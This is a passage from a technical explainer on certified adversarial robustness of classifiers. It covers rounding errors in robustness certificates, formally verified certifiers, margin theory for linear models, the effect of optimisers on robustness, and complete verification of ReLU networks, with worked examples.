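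They also attacked randomized smoothing and found violations on up to 21.11 percent of images when the method used 100 noisy copies of each input. With 10,000 copies and the same noise level, the rate was 4.79 percent, so much of the higher figure probably comes from the small number of copies, not from rounding.

Most of these violations are tiny. In one case, with pixel values between 0 and 255, the computed radius was 333.6087764918925, and a perturbation of measured size 333.6087764918924 changed the prediction from 1 to 0. A difference in the 13th decimal place has no practical importance for an image, but it does refute the certificate as stated. Rounding errors can also be much larger. Jin and colleagues constructed a linear classifier with very large inputs and very small weights where the error in the radius was on the order of 1,000.

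Subtracting a small constant from every radius does not reliably fix the problem, because the rounding error depends on the number of features and the size of the numbers involved. Jin and colleagues report that attacks can succeed even after subtracting 0.1. They propose interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a lower and an upper bound. With three decimal places, for example, 1/3 becomes the interval from 0.333 to 0.334. Each operation rounds the lower bound down and the upper bound up, so the final interval must contain the true distance, and its lower end is a safe radius. With interval arithmetic, the violation rate for random linear classifiers fell to zero under both rules.

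### The certifier may contain errors

A certifier is a program, so it can have bugs even if the underlying theorem is correct. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) examined a certifier by Leino and colleagues. That certifier relies on the kind of bound behind the CLEVER score, which limits how fast the gap between two class scores can change. If the program underestimates this bound, it certifies radii that are too large.

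Rounding in the certifier can produce false guarantees, even for a linear classifier. In one example, the model has a single feature x and two classes with scores wx and −wx, where w is about 10⁻³⁸. The gap between the scores is 2w|x| and changes at a rate of 2w as x changes, so the true distance to the decision boundary is |x|. The certifier rounded the rate to zero, so it certified every prediction at every radius.

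The other two flaws were programming mistakes. When all the scores were equal, the certifier certified the prediction as robust at any radius, although a tie means the input is on the decision boundary. The certifier also added a small constant to avoid dividing by zero, which made it underestimate the rate of change for networks with small weights. Tobler and colleagues exploited this second mistake with an ordinary digit classifier that had no robustness training. They shrank the weights in one layer and enlarged those in the next to compensate. The certifier then reported a certified accuracy of 98.42 percent at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58, but they found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the 10,000 test images.

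They wrote a replacement in Dafny, a programming language with a tool that checks proofs about the code. The proof establishes that whenever the program returns "certified", the prediction meets a formal definition of robustness. It rules out all three flaws:

- The program calculates with exact fractions, so it never rounds a positive rate down to zero.
- It checks the gap to every rival class, including those that tie with the winner.
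- It approaches the rate of change from above. The older program used a method that approaches it from below, so stopping early could give a radius that was too large.

On a digit classifier that nobody had tampered with, the new program certified 95.74 percent of test images and the old one 95.76 percent, so the old certifier was close to correct on this model. The proof matters most when a model comes from someone with a reason to mislead. Finding the bounds took 17 minutes for the digit classifier and 19 hours for a CIFAR-10 model, although each prediction then needed only about 8 milliseconds.

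### The certificate has to describe the deployed computation

The Dafny proof still describes a network that calculates with real numbers, as Tobler and colleagues acknowledge. The certifier avoids rounding by using exact fractions, but the network still rounds whenever it scores an input. To test whether this rounding matters, Murray searched for counterexamples on three ordinary image classifiers and found none for any certified test image at the standard radii. Murray did find counterexamples around other certified inputs, but only at radii of about two millionths or less.

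Murray then altered the networks by adding large constants that cancel out in exact arithmetic but leave rounding errors in 32-bit arithmetic. The altered digit classifier was still 98.33 percent accurate, and the verified certifier approved 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at a radius of 0.3. For 24 of these, Murray found an image within the radius that the network labelled differently. For the altered CIFAR-10 network, the number was 370, or 7.9 percent of the certified images.

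To solve this, Murray requires a larger gap between the scores, with an allowance for the worst rounding error at x and anywhere within the radius. The new check rejected every false certificate found in these experiments. On the unaltered digit classifier, it lowered the certified share only from 95.74 to 95.50 percent. On CIFAR-10, the share fell from 46.12 to 18.90 percent, but measurements of the network's actual rounding errors raised it to 32.95 percent.

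The rounding errors also depend on the order of operations. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0 when calculated from left to right, because 2²⁴ + 1 is rounded to 2²⁴, while 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives 1. A linear score is also a sum, and different hardware and software may add its terms in different orders.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, used such sums to hide switches in a digit classifier. With the same weights and graphics processor, one version was 98.11 percent accurate when it processed images ten at a time and 0.11 percent accurate when it processed them one at a time. All ten verifier configurations they tested missed a switch that depended on the number format.

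Szász and colleagues prove that the bounds from interval arithmetic cover the deployed model's result if the verifier uses the same number format, rounding rules and order of operations. If the order is unknown or varies between runs, the bounds can miss possible results. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) suggests either modelling the arithmetic of the deployed code or using quantized networks, which avoid floating-point numbers.

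Preprocessing is part of the deployed computation too. Many systems rescale each feature before classification, and a radius for the processed input does not apply to the raw input, as with the compressed images earlier. Suppose the example classifier receives its second feature after division by 0.1. For the rescaled input (3, 1), the ℓ2 distance is still 1.6. The raw input is (3, 0.1), and in raw units the weights are (3, 40), so the distance is 8/√(3² + 40²), or about 0.2. Applying the radius of 1.6 to the raw input would overstate its robustness about eightfold. A certificate covers changes to the raw input only if f includes every step from that input to the label, in the number format that the deployed system uses.

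## Do two linear classifiers that agree on the data share a guarantee?

Two linear classifiers can give the same label to every input in a data set and still have very different certificates. Let f be the classifier from the worked example, with w = (3, 4) and b = −5, and let g have w = (0, 1) and b = −0.9. Suppose the data consist of two positive inputs, (3, 1) and (2, 2), and two negative ones, (0, 0) and (0, 0.5). Both classifiers label all four correctly:

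| Input | Score of f | Score of g | ℓ2 distance, f | ℓ2 distance, g | ℓ∞ distance, f | ℓ∞ distance, g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 8 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 0.1 | 1.14 | 0.1 |
| (2, 2) | 9 | 1.1 | 1.8 | 1.1 | 1.29 | 1.1 |
| (0, 0) | −5 | −0.9 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.71 | 0.9 |
| (0, 0.5) | −3 | −0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.43 | 0.4 |

The input (3, 1) is 16 times as far from the decision boundary of f as from that of g in ℓ2 distance. The perturbation (0, −0.2) moves this input to (3, 0.8), where f has a score of 7.2 and g a score of −0.1, so only g's label changes. The certificate for f at (3, 1) covers this perturbation, but the same guarantee would be false for g.

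At (0, 0), g has a larger ℓ∞ distance than f, 0.9 against 0.71, so f is not more robust than g in every case.

### Identical scores are not enough either

If two linear classifiers agree on the labels of a few points, their scores have the same sign at those points, but the distance from a point to the decision boundary can differ between them. This distance can differ even if the two models return exactly the same scores on all natural inputs.

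We can add a third feature to the example that is zero in all the data, like a corner pixel that is always black. If its weight is k, f becomes a classifier with weights (3, 4, k). No score changes on natural inputs, because the new weight is always multiplied by zero. But an attacker can change the third feature, so the ℓ2 distance from (3, 1, 0) to the decision boundary is 8/√(25 + k²), which is 1.6 for k = 0, about 0.62 for k = 12 and about 0.08 for k = 100.

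Tanay, Andrews and Griffin (2018), in *Built-in Vulnerabilities to Imperceptible Adversarial Perturbations*, started with a linear classifier that separates handwritten 3s from 7s. They changed its weights by adding k times the direction in which the training images vary least, for five values of k between 0 and 100. All five models had a test error of 2.0 percent, but the perturbations needed to fool them shrank as k grew. Tanay and Griffin had proposed the idea in *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016), where they relate the strength of a linear classifier's adversarial examples to the angle between its weights and those of the classifier that picks the class whose average is nearest to the input.

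### A ceiling for every classifier

The data do limit how large the distances can be. Let x and x′ be two inputs with different labels, and let h be any classifier, linear or not, that labels both correctly. Then

d(x; h) + d(x′; h) ≤ ‖x − x′‖

To prove this, suppose d(x; h) + d(x′; h) were larger than ‖x − x′‖. Then some point z on the segment between x and x′ would be less than d(x; h) from x and less than d(x′; h) from x′. No perturbation smaller than d(x; h) changes the prediction at x, so h would give z the same label as x. By the same argument, h would give z the same label as x′. This is impossible because x and x′ have different labels.

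In the example, (2, 2) and (0, 0.5) are 2.5 apart in ℓ2. Their distances to the decision boundary add up to 2.4 for f and 1.5 for g.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured such gaps in four image collections, with pixel values between 0 and 1. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet contains some of the ImageNet classes. Both include a few duplicate images with conflicting labels and a few very noisy ones, which the figures leave out. Half the smallest gap is the largest radius that all training images could have at once:

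| Data set | Smallest ℓ∞ gap between classes | Half the gap | Usual attack limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.369 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.106 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.047 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.090 | 0.005 |

Yang and colleagues also prove that a classifier can reach this ceiling by assigning each input to the class with the nearest member. If the classes are at least 2r apart, an input that has moved by less than r from its own class is still more than r from every other class, so its label stays the same. This classifier is generally nonlinear, and the networks that Yang and colleagues trained with existing methods fell well short of what the theorem allows.

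The inequality sets an upper limit on the distance but no lower limit. A classifier with a distance of 0.001 at every input satisfies it, so two classifiers with the same upper limit can have any two distances below that limit.

### A floor that linear classifiers share

Any linear classifier that is correct on all training points of a class gives the same label to every point in their convex hull. The convex hull is the set of all weighted averages of the training points, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. For three points in a plane, it is the triangle with those corners. These classifiers therefore share a lower limit on robustness, because changing an input cannot change its label while the input stays inside the hull.

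The proof takes one line. If z = λ₁x₁ + … + λₙxₙ is such an average, then

w·z + b = λ₁(w·x₁ + b) + … + λₙ(w·xₙ + b)

An average of positive scores is positive, so z gets the positive label. The same argument works for negative scores and, with several classes, for the gap between the highest score and each of the others. A point inside the hull is therefore at least as far from the decision boundary as from the hull's edge.

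For example, if we add positive training points at (2, 0), (4, 0) and (3, 2), they form a triangle around (3, 1). The ℓ2 distance from (3, 1) to the nearest edge is 1/√5, or about 0.45. Every linear classifier that labels all three corners correctly has a decision boundary at least this far from (3, 1). The distance is 1.6 for f but only 0.1 for g, so g must misclassify at least one corner. It misclassifies both (2, 0) and (4, 0), where its score is −0.9.

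This guarantee covers a whole set of models, but it requires more than d points in d dimensions. Any d points lie in a common hyperplane, so their hull has no interior and the floor is zero. In the original data, the two positive inputs, (3, 1) and (2, 2), lie on the line where the features add up to 4. A classifier with w = (1, 1) and b = −3.99 labels all four inputs correctly, but its boundary is only 0.007 from each positive input.

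Even a large training set has points at the corners of its hull, where the floor is also zero. Rajput, Feng and colleagues (2019) prove in *Does Data Augmentation Lead to Positive Margin?* that one must add at least d + 1 artificial points to d-dimensional data to ensure that every linear classifier that fits the enlarged data keeps some distance from all the original points. For digit images with 784 pixels, that means at least 785 points. Adding d + 1 points can even guarantee the largest distance that the data allow, but choosing them requires knowing the best boundary in advance.

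Adding random noise to the training points is much less efficient. Suppose someone makes a million noisy copies of digit images, each with noise of ℓ2 size r. Rajput and colleagues prove a bound which implies that, with 99 percent probability, the distance guaranteed for every linear classifier that fits the augmented data is at most 0.22r. Getting close to r would take a number of copies that grows exponentially with d. Larger noise works better. If its size is somewhat below √d times the best possible distance, on the order of d² copies per training point are enough to guarantee a constant fraction of that distance.

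The convex-hull floor usually gives no guarantee for new images. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) argue in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* that a new input almost surely falls outside the convex hull of the training set when the data has more than 100 dimensions. *Over-parameterization* (2022) reports that test images also fall outside the hull, both as pixels and in the 64-dimensional features that trained models compute from them. An input outside the hull of the whole training set is also outside the hull of its own class.

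Labels from the other class force some predictions outside the hull. For example, every linear classifier that correctly labels (0, 0) negative and (3, 1) positive must also label (6, 2) positive. If it labeled (6, 2) negative, it would have to label (3, 1) negative too, because (3, 1) is halfway between (0, 0) and (6, 2). But this applies only to inputs that lie behind the training points as seen from the other class, and an attacker would find other inputs easier to change.

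The floor does not hold for nonlinear models in general, because their score at the average of two inputs need not equal the average of the two scores. For example, a one-feature classifier that predicts "positive" when |x| > 1 correctly labels the positive inputs −2 and 2 but labels their midpoint, 0, negative. Rajput and colleagues note that a sufficiently flexible set of classifiers always includes one that fits the data with zero distance to its decision boundary. They recover a floor for nonlinear classifiers only by assuming that the label is constant on the convex hull of any small cluster of training points from the same class. Even then, a positive floor requires about d + 1 artificial points for every original one in the worst case.

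### The classifier with the largest worst-case distance

If many linear classifiers fit the training data, one can ask which of them has the largest worst-case distance, meaning the distance at the training input nearest to its boundary. Faghri, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias*, restate a result from robust optimisation that answers this. For data that a linear classifier can separate, three descriptions pick out the same classifier:

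- It tolerates the largest perturbations of the training inputs without an error.
- It has the maximum margin, which is the standard name for the largest worst-case distance.
- It has the smallest dual norm ‖w‖* among classifiers whose correct scores are all at least 1 in absolute value.

Rescaling a classifier doesn't move its boundary, so we can always scale it until its smallest absolute score on the training data is 1. The distance formula then gives a worst-case distance of 1/‖w‖*, which is largest when ‖w‖* is smallest.

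Because the dual norm depends on how one measures perturbations, the winner does too. These are the worst-case distances on the four inputs of the example:

| Classifier | w | b | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f | (3, 4) | −5 | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| g | (0, 1) | −0.9 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Best for ℓ∞ | (1, 0) | −1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Best for ℓ2 | (4, 3) | −7.75 | 0.89 | 1.25 | 1.56 |
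| Best for ℓ1 | (1, 1) | −2.25 | 0.88 | 1.24 | 1.75 |

Each of the last three classifiers is optimal in its own norm because it reaches the ceiling. The inputs (2, 2) and (0, 0.5) have different labels and are 2 apart in ℓ∞, 2.5 in ℓ2 and 3.5 in ℓ1, and no classifier of any kind can have a worst-case distance above half the gap in any of these norms. On most data sets, linear classifiers cannot reach this ceiling. They must classify the whole convex hull of each class correctly, so their worst-case distance is at most half the gap between the two hulls, which may be much closer together than any two training points.

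A maximum-margin classifier need not have the largest distance at every input. At (3, 1), the ℓ2 maximum-margin classifier has a distance of 1.45, less than the 1.6 for f. It has a larger margin than f because its distance is greater at (0, 0.5), where f's distance is smallest.

### How the optimiser chooses among them

Ordinary training does not ask for a maximum margin. It lowers a loss, a measure of how badly the scores fit the training labels. With more features than training points, there are typically infinitely many linear classifiers that fit the data perfectly, and the training algorithm determines which of them comes out. Faghri and colleagues combine the result above with an earlier theorem about this choice. They obtain a different kind of robustness for each of three algorithms:

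- Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its effect on the loss. It approaches the classifier with the smallest ℓ2 norm of w, which is the most robust to ℓ2 perturbations.
- Sign gradient descent changes every weight by the same amount and uses only the direction of the effect. It approaches the smallest ℓ∞ norm of w, which gives the most robustness to ℓ1 perturbations.
- Coordinate descent changes only the weight with the largest effect. It approaches the smallest ℓ1 norm of w, which gives the most robustness to ℓ∞ perturbations.

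In experiments on synthetic data, the differences between the algorithms grew with the number of features per training point. The theorem assumes separable data, a particular loss function and sufficiently small steps, and it applies in the limit of infinitely many steps. It covers the constant b only if one treats b as the weight of an extra feature that always equals 1. Adding a very small penalty on the chosen norm of w to the loss leads to the same classifiers.

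The guarantee also depends on how the model is written down. A convolutional network slides a small set of weights across its input, and without nonlinear steps it computes a linear score like any other linear classifier. Faghri and colleagues show that gradient descent on such a network with two layers favours robustness to a different set of perturbations, those whose strength is limited at each frequency. The certified distances can therefore change even when the data, the algorithm and the set of available functions stay the same.

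The kind of robustness a classifier has can change during a single training run. *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* (Fan and Szepesvári, 2026) studies Adam, an optimiser that includes a small constant ε to avoid dividing by zero. While the gradients are large compared with ε, Adam behaves much like sign gradient descent, and the classifier becomes nearly optimal for ℓ1 perturbations. Later, Adam's steps become proportional to the gradient, and the classifier moves slowly towards the ℓ2 optimum.

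The classifier changes much later than the steps do. If the step size shrinks with the square root of the number of steps, the steps change after a time proportional to the square of log(1/ε), but the time to reach a given ℓ2 quality grows like a power of 1/ε. In experiments with 64 training points and 128 features, Fan and Szepesvári checked the classifier after the steps had become close to gradient steps. At the smallest ε they tried, about 83 percent of the gap in worst-case ℓ2 distance between the best ℓ1 classifier and the ℓ2 optimum remained. Stopping the same run at different times can therefore produce classifiers with perfect training accuracy but different radii.

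### What adversarial training adds

Adversarial training lowers the loss on the worst permitted perturbation of each training input, instead of on the input itself. For a linear classifier and a size limit of c, that perturbation lowers each correct score by c‖w‖*, where ‖w‖* is the dual norm of the weights, and training computes the loss from the reduced score. This directly favours weights with a small dual norm, so one might expect it to remove the influence of the optimiser.

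*The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues, 2024) shows that two linear classifiers that agree on the training data need not share a robustness guarantee. When the training data are robustly linearly separable, many linear classifiers withstand all perturbations up to size c on those data, and which one training produces depends on the norm associated with the algorithm. Gradient descent finds the one whose weight vector w has the smallest ℓ2 norm, even if the perturbations are ℓ∞. In simulations with ℓ∞ perturbations, gradient descent had a larger gap between robust accuracy on training and test data than coordinate descent, although the two generalised similarly without perturbations.

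However, matching the optimiser to the threat model does not always give the best robustness on new inputs. Tsilivis and colleagues compare upper bounds on the robust error and find that which norm is better to keep small also depends on the data. If the true classifier uses nearly all features but each input has only a few nonzero ones, keeping the ℓ2 norm small gives the better bound, even against ℓ∞ perturbations.

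The radius c used in training also changes the result. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (Feng and Paudice, 2026) proves that gradient descent with ℓ∞ perturbations converges to the direction of w with the largest ℓ2 margin over all the perturbed inputs. Earlier work had proved this only for extremely small steps, while this theorem allows any constant step size. In the example, with b chosen freely, this direction is (4, 3) for c = 0, (2, 1) for c = 0.5, and (1, 0) from c = 0.75 up to the limit of 1. The worst-case ℓ∞ distances of these three classifiers are 0.89, 0.92 and 1. Training with c = 0.5 therefore gives a classifier that withstands perturbations of any size below 0.92, short of the best possible value of 1.

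Real training stops long before the limit. Feng and Paudice prove that the error in the direction of w shrinks at least as fast as a constant times (ln ln t)/(ln t), where t is the number of steps, and give a two-point data set on which it shrinks no faster. This ratio is about 0.19 after a million steps and 0.15 after a billion. They also construct data sets on which the adversarial loss stays above a fixed value for any chosen number of steps, whatever the step size. Each contains a single input with one large feature and a huge number of tiny ones. The weights on the tiny features keep oscillating around zero, and their absolute values add up to a large ℓ1 norm.

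Weights on useless features can also come from the training sample. In *Tail Geometry and Statistical Efficiency of Adversarial Ramp Fitting*, Wang, Wang and Chen (2026) analyse a model in which some features carry information about the class and the rest are pure noise. With unlimited data, the best robust classifier gives the noise features zero weight, but a classifier fitted to a finite sample gives them some weight because some of the noise happens to correlate with the labels. In one of their settings, the variance of these weights was almost 30 times that of a much simpler method, which averages the inputs after multiplying each by its label. The noise differs from sample to sample, so retraining on fresh data from the same source gives different weights and hence different distances.

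Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that this can make robustness much harder to learn than accuracy. They consider data sources for which some linear classifier is perfectly accurate and robust at radius r. With n training points, the maximum-margin algorithm has an expected error on the order of 1/n on new inputs. But every learning algorithm has an expected robust loss at least on the order of d/n for some source in this family. Getting the robust loss as low as the error can therefore take about d times as many training points. The factor of d disappears if the gap between the classes exceeds what radius r requires by an amount that does not shrink as d grows.

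## Why does the linear formula fail for neural networks?

The proof of the distance formula relies on the fact that a linear classifier's score changes at the same rate everywhere. In a neural network, the rate of change depends on the input, so the slope at x describes the score only near x. The decision boundary may lie where the slope is very different.

A network with a single input z is enough to show the problem. Many networks consist of ReLU units (short for "rectified linear unit"). Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. The following network has one such unit and predicts "positive" when its score is above zero:

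g(z) = 1 − 0.1z − 5·max(0, z − 0.2)

At z = 0, the score is 1, the unit outputs zero and the slope is −0.1, so the linear formula gives a distance of 1/0.1 = 10. But when z passes 0.2, the unit switches on and the slope becomes −5.1, so the score reaches zero at z = 2/5.1, or about 0.39. The score only rises as z decreases from 0, so the minimal adversarial distance is about 0.39, and the formula overstates it by a factor of about 25.

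The formula can also underestimate the distance. The score 1 − 5z + 4.9·max(0, z − 0.1) falls steeply until z = 0.1 and then flattens. At z = 0, the formula gives 0.2, but the true distance is 5.1. A distance computed from the local slope is therefore neither a lower nor an upper bound on the true distance.

Local slopes are still useful for finding attacks. In *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, Hein and Andriushchenko use them to choose a perturbation, then search for the length at which the label changes, because the length from the formula may be wrong. Running the network on the altered input shows whether the attack worked. A certificate cannot be checked this way, so it needs a different proof.

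Four kinds of method supply one. On the example at z = 0, they give these radii:

| Method | What it requires | Radius |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regions | ReLU units or similar | 0.2 |
| Slope bounds | A proven limit on the slope around the input | 0.2 |
| Complete verification | Enough computing time | 0.39 |
| Randomized smoothing | Replacing the classifier with a noise-averaged one | 0.39 |

### Distances within a linear region

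As long as no ReLU unit switches on or off, the network only multiplies by constants and adds, so its scores are linear. Inputs with the same pattern of on and off units form a linear region with flat sides. The example has two regions, which meet at z = 0.2.

Croce and colleagues use these regions to compute a certificate:

1. Run the input x through the network and record which units are on.
2. Combine the weights of all layers, leaving out the units that are off. This gives the linear scores that the network computes throughout the region, and it takes little more work than an ordinary prediction.
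3. Apply the linear formula to these scores to get the distance to their decision boundary. In the example, this is 10.
4. Apply the same formula to each hidden unit to get the distance at which it would switch. The smallest of these is the distance to the region's edge, here 0.2.
5. Certify the smaller of the two distances.

If a perturbation is smaller than the distances to both the decision boundary and the edge of the region, it cannot change the label. The input stays inside the region, where the network is identical to a linear classifier, and does not reach the boundary. When the boundary is nearer than the edge, the certificate is exact, and the linear formula is correct for the network too. For instance, at z = 0.3 the score is 0.47 and the slope is −5.1, so the boundary is 0.092 away, while the edge is 0.1 away.

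This rarely happens after ordinary training, because the regions are small. Croce and colleagues therefore added a penalty during training for inputs that lie close to a region's edge or to the decision boundary. The table gives the share of test images for which they could then prove the exact ℓ2 distance:

| Images | Network | Ordinary training | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 1 hidden layer | 1.12% | 99.97% |
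| Traffic signs | 10 hidden layers | 0.14% | 94.86% |
| Traffic signs | Convolutional | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Clothing | 1 hidden layer | 0.37% | 11.22% |
| Handwritten digits | 1 hidden layer | 0.02% | 0.20% |

The convolutional network was the most accurate on traffic signs, with an error of 7.40 percent compared with 11.15 percent for the network with one hidden layer, but it yielded no exact distances.

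Exact distances, where available, show how far off an attack can be. For one traffic-sign network, Croce and colleagues had the exact distance for 12,596 of the 12,630 test images. They compared these distances with the perturbations found by Carlini and Wagner's strong attack. The perturbations were at least 10 percent too large for 2,330 images and 235 percent too large in the worst case. The attack took 16,327 seconds, compared with 1,701 for the certificates.

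Singla and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates Against Adversarial Examples for ReLU Networks*, derive the same kind of region certificate and then, for networks with one hidden layer, consider points outside the region. The nearest point on the decision boundary must lie in some linear region, so one can compute the distance from x to the boundary of the linear score for every possible on/off pattern and keep the smallest. In the example, the "off" pattern gives 10. The "on" pattern has the score 2 − 5.1z and gives 0.39, which is the true distance.

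However, a network with 100 hidden units has 2¹⁰⁰ patterns, or about 10³⁰. To avoid listing them, Singla and Feizi find the lowest score that any pattern gives at x and divide it by a slope that no pattern exceeds. The lowest score and the steepest slope may belong to different patterns, which makes the radius smaller than necessary. In the example, the lowest score is 1 (unit off) and the steepest slope is 5.1 (unit on), so the radius drops to 0.196.

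### Limits on how fast the score can change

The slope of a network varies, but a limit on it is enough for a proof. If the gap between the winning score and a rival's is 1, and the gap never shrinks by more than 5.1 per unit of distance, it cannot close within a distance of 1/5.1. Such a limit is called a Lipschitz constant. Hein and Andriushchenko apply this idea in a region around the input:

1. Choose a search radius R.
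2. Find a number L that the slope of the gap, measured in the dual norm, does not exceed anywhere within distance R of x.
3. Certify the smaller of R and the gap divided by L. The limit L says nothing about points further away than R, so the certificate must stop there.
4. Try other values of R, take the smallest result over all rival classes each time, and keep the best radius.

| R | Largest slope within R | Gap divided by slope | Certified radius |
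|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 10 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 5.1 | 0.196 | 0.196 |

As noted earlier, the result is exact for a linear classifier. For other models, the radius is usually too small because the method assumes that the gap shrinks at the maximum rate all the way. (The theorem requires scores whose slope changes continuously, and a ReLU's slope jumps. Hein and Andriushchenko use a smooth approximation of the ReLU, but the argument also works for ReLU networks if L covers the slopes on both sides of each jump.)

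The difficult step is finding L. Overestimating it keeps the guarantee valid but reduces the certified radius, sometimes drastically. Hein and Andriushchenko tested digit classifiers that score an image by its similarity to each training image. With standard training, the average certified ℓ2 radius was 0.058, while their attack needed an average perturbation of 1.91, about 33 times as large. When they trained the classifier to have smaller slopes, the average perturbation needed rose to 3.12, so the classifier had probably become more robust, but the certified radius fell to 0.045. They think the radius likely fell because of their estimate of L, which adds up a separate worst case for each pair of training images.

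The simplest way to find L for a network with many layers is to multiply the layers' individual limits. If one layer stretches distances by a factor of at most a and the next by at most b, the two together stretch them by at most ab. In the example, the first layer turns z into the pair z and max(0, z − 0.2), which stretches distances by up to √2. The second adds these two values with weights −0.1 and −5, which stretches distances by up to 5.001. The product is 7.07, although the true maximum is 5.1, so the radius falls from 0.196 to 0.14. Such overestimates multiply with each further layer.

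One way around this is to build the network so that no layer can stretch distances. When the input moves by some ℓ2 distance, the list of class scores then moves by at most the same distance. The gap between two scores can change by at most √2 times that distance, so the gap divided by √2 is a certified radius, which takes almost no time to compute.

Restricting every layer so that it cannot enlarge a change in its input lowers the network's accuracy. Singla and Feizi (2022), in *Improved techniques for deterministic l_2 robustness*, recover some of that accuracy by replacing the final layer with a small unrestricted network that has one hidden layer. They certify the small network separately. If no change smaller than r in its inputs alters the label, then no change smaller than r in the image does either, because the earlier layers cannot enlarge the change. On CIFAR-10, with a network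 of six restricted layers, this and their other modifications raised certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255 from 60.09 to 67.13 percent and ordinary accuracy from 76.68 to 79.36 percent.

### Checking every case

Given enough time, a complete verifier returns either a proof or a counterexample for a chosen perturbation size. The leading tools for ReLU networks use a method called branch and bound:

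1. For each unit, calculate the lowest and highest value that its weighted sum can take under any permitted perturbation. If the sign cannot change, the unit is stable and acts as a linear function.
2. Replace each unstable unit with linear limits that enclose its true output, and use them to calculate a lower bound on the score gap. If the bound is positive, the proof is complete.
3. Otherwise, pick an unstable unit and treat "on" and "off" as separate cases. Each case has fewer unstable units and so gives tighter bounds.
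4. Continue until every case has a positive bound or a search finds a counterexample.

In the example, suppose the attacker can change z by up to 0.4. The "off" case covers values of z up to 0.2, where the score is at least 0.98. The "on" case covers values from 0.2 to 0.4, and the score at 0.4 is −0.04, which is a counterexample. With a limit of 0.39, the lowest score is 0.011, which proves robustness. Repeating the check with other limits can make the gap between the largest limit proved robust and the smallest limit with a counterexample as small as needed.

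Splitting into cases is necessary because separate limits for each unit ignore how the units vary together. Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026) use this weakness to build hard tests for verifiers in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*. For example, the difference max(0, s + 0.1) − max(0, s), for s between −1 and 1, is never negative because the first term is at least as large as the second. But a verifier that bounds the terms separately uses only a minimum of 0 for the first and a maximum of 1 for the second, so its lower bound on the difference is −1. Splitting the range at the two points where the terms switch on gives the correct bound, but a network can contain thousands of such pairs.

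The number of cases can double with every unstable unit. In *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen (2025) describe the computation needed for complete verification as exponential in the number of these units. No method is likely to avoid this in general, because Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that exact verification is NP-complete, as Singla and Feizi note.

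Verifying ReLU networks is hard because they can encode NP-complete problems. In a benchmark from the 2026 verification contest, Ladner and colleagues describe networks that encode 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions such as "a or b or not c". Each input of the network stands for one variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. A single ReLU unit can check a condition. For the condition above, max(0, 1 − a − b − (1 − c)) is 1 if the values violate it and 0 if they satisfy it. Further units detect inputs strictly between 0 and 1, so that these don't count as solutions. The network then has a counterexample if and only if the conditions have a solution, so a fast verifier for all ReLU networks, or even just those with one hidden layer, would also be a fast solver for 3-SAT.

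### What verifiers can handle in practice

NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and many practical tasks are far easier. The 2026 contest included collision-avoidance networks for aircraft, with five inputs and 300 hidden units, and VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Network size is a poor guide to difficulty, since the attacker could change one pixel in some VGG16 tasks and all 150,528 input values in others. The contest's vision transformers had only two or three layers and an accuracy of about 60 percent on unaltered CIFAR-10 images, and the attacker could change each pixel by only one brightness level.

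Troxell and colleagues tested five leading verifiers on 225 tasks for which they had proved robustness by construction. They allowed 600 seconds per task. They also used two older sets of tasks, with a limit of 360 seconds, for which the answers were not known in advance. The table shows how many tasks each tool solved:

| Verifier | 225 constructed tasks | 90 tasks on digit networks | 30 tasks on convolutional networks |
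|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 193 | 41 | 15 |
| NeuralSAT | 188 | 35 | 18 |
| PyRAT | 160 | 47 | 8 |
| Marabou | 122 | 38 | 20 |
| nnenum | 105 | 37 | 3 |

No tool came first on all three sets, and none solved much more than half of the digit tasks. Tools failed some of the constructed tasks because they did not support that type of network. The tests ran without graphics processors, which α,β-CROWN is designed to use, so the figures probably understate its performance.

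Troxell and colleagues knew the correct answers, so they could also detect errors by the verifiers. When they set the perturbation limit to 99.9 percent of the exact distance, several verifiers reported counterexamples that did not exist, mainly because of numerical tolerances. In a separate test with networks that were not robust, they found a bug that made one popular verifier report them as robust, which its developers have since fixed.

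Tolerances also caused trouble in the contest, because the organisers used to accept counterexamples that slightly exceeded the stated limits, so one tool's proof and another's counterexample could both count as correct. From 2026, a counterexample must lie strictly within the input limits. If it changes the label only when a small numerical tolerance is allowed, it still earns points but no longer counts as evidence against another tool's proof.

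Training greatly affects how long verification takes. Croce and colleagues ran a solver on 1,000 digit images, with a limit of two minutes per image. For an ordinary convolutional network, it ran for almost 2,000 minutes and certified at most about 1 percent of the images. When the network was trained with their penalty, the solver needed between 35 and 79 minutes and settled at least 99.3 percent.

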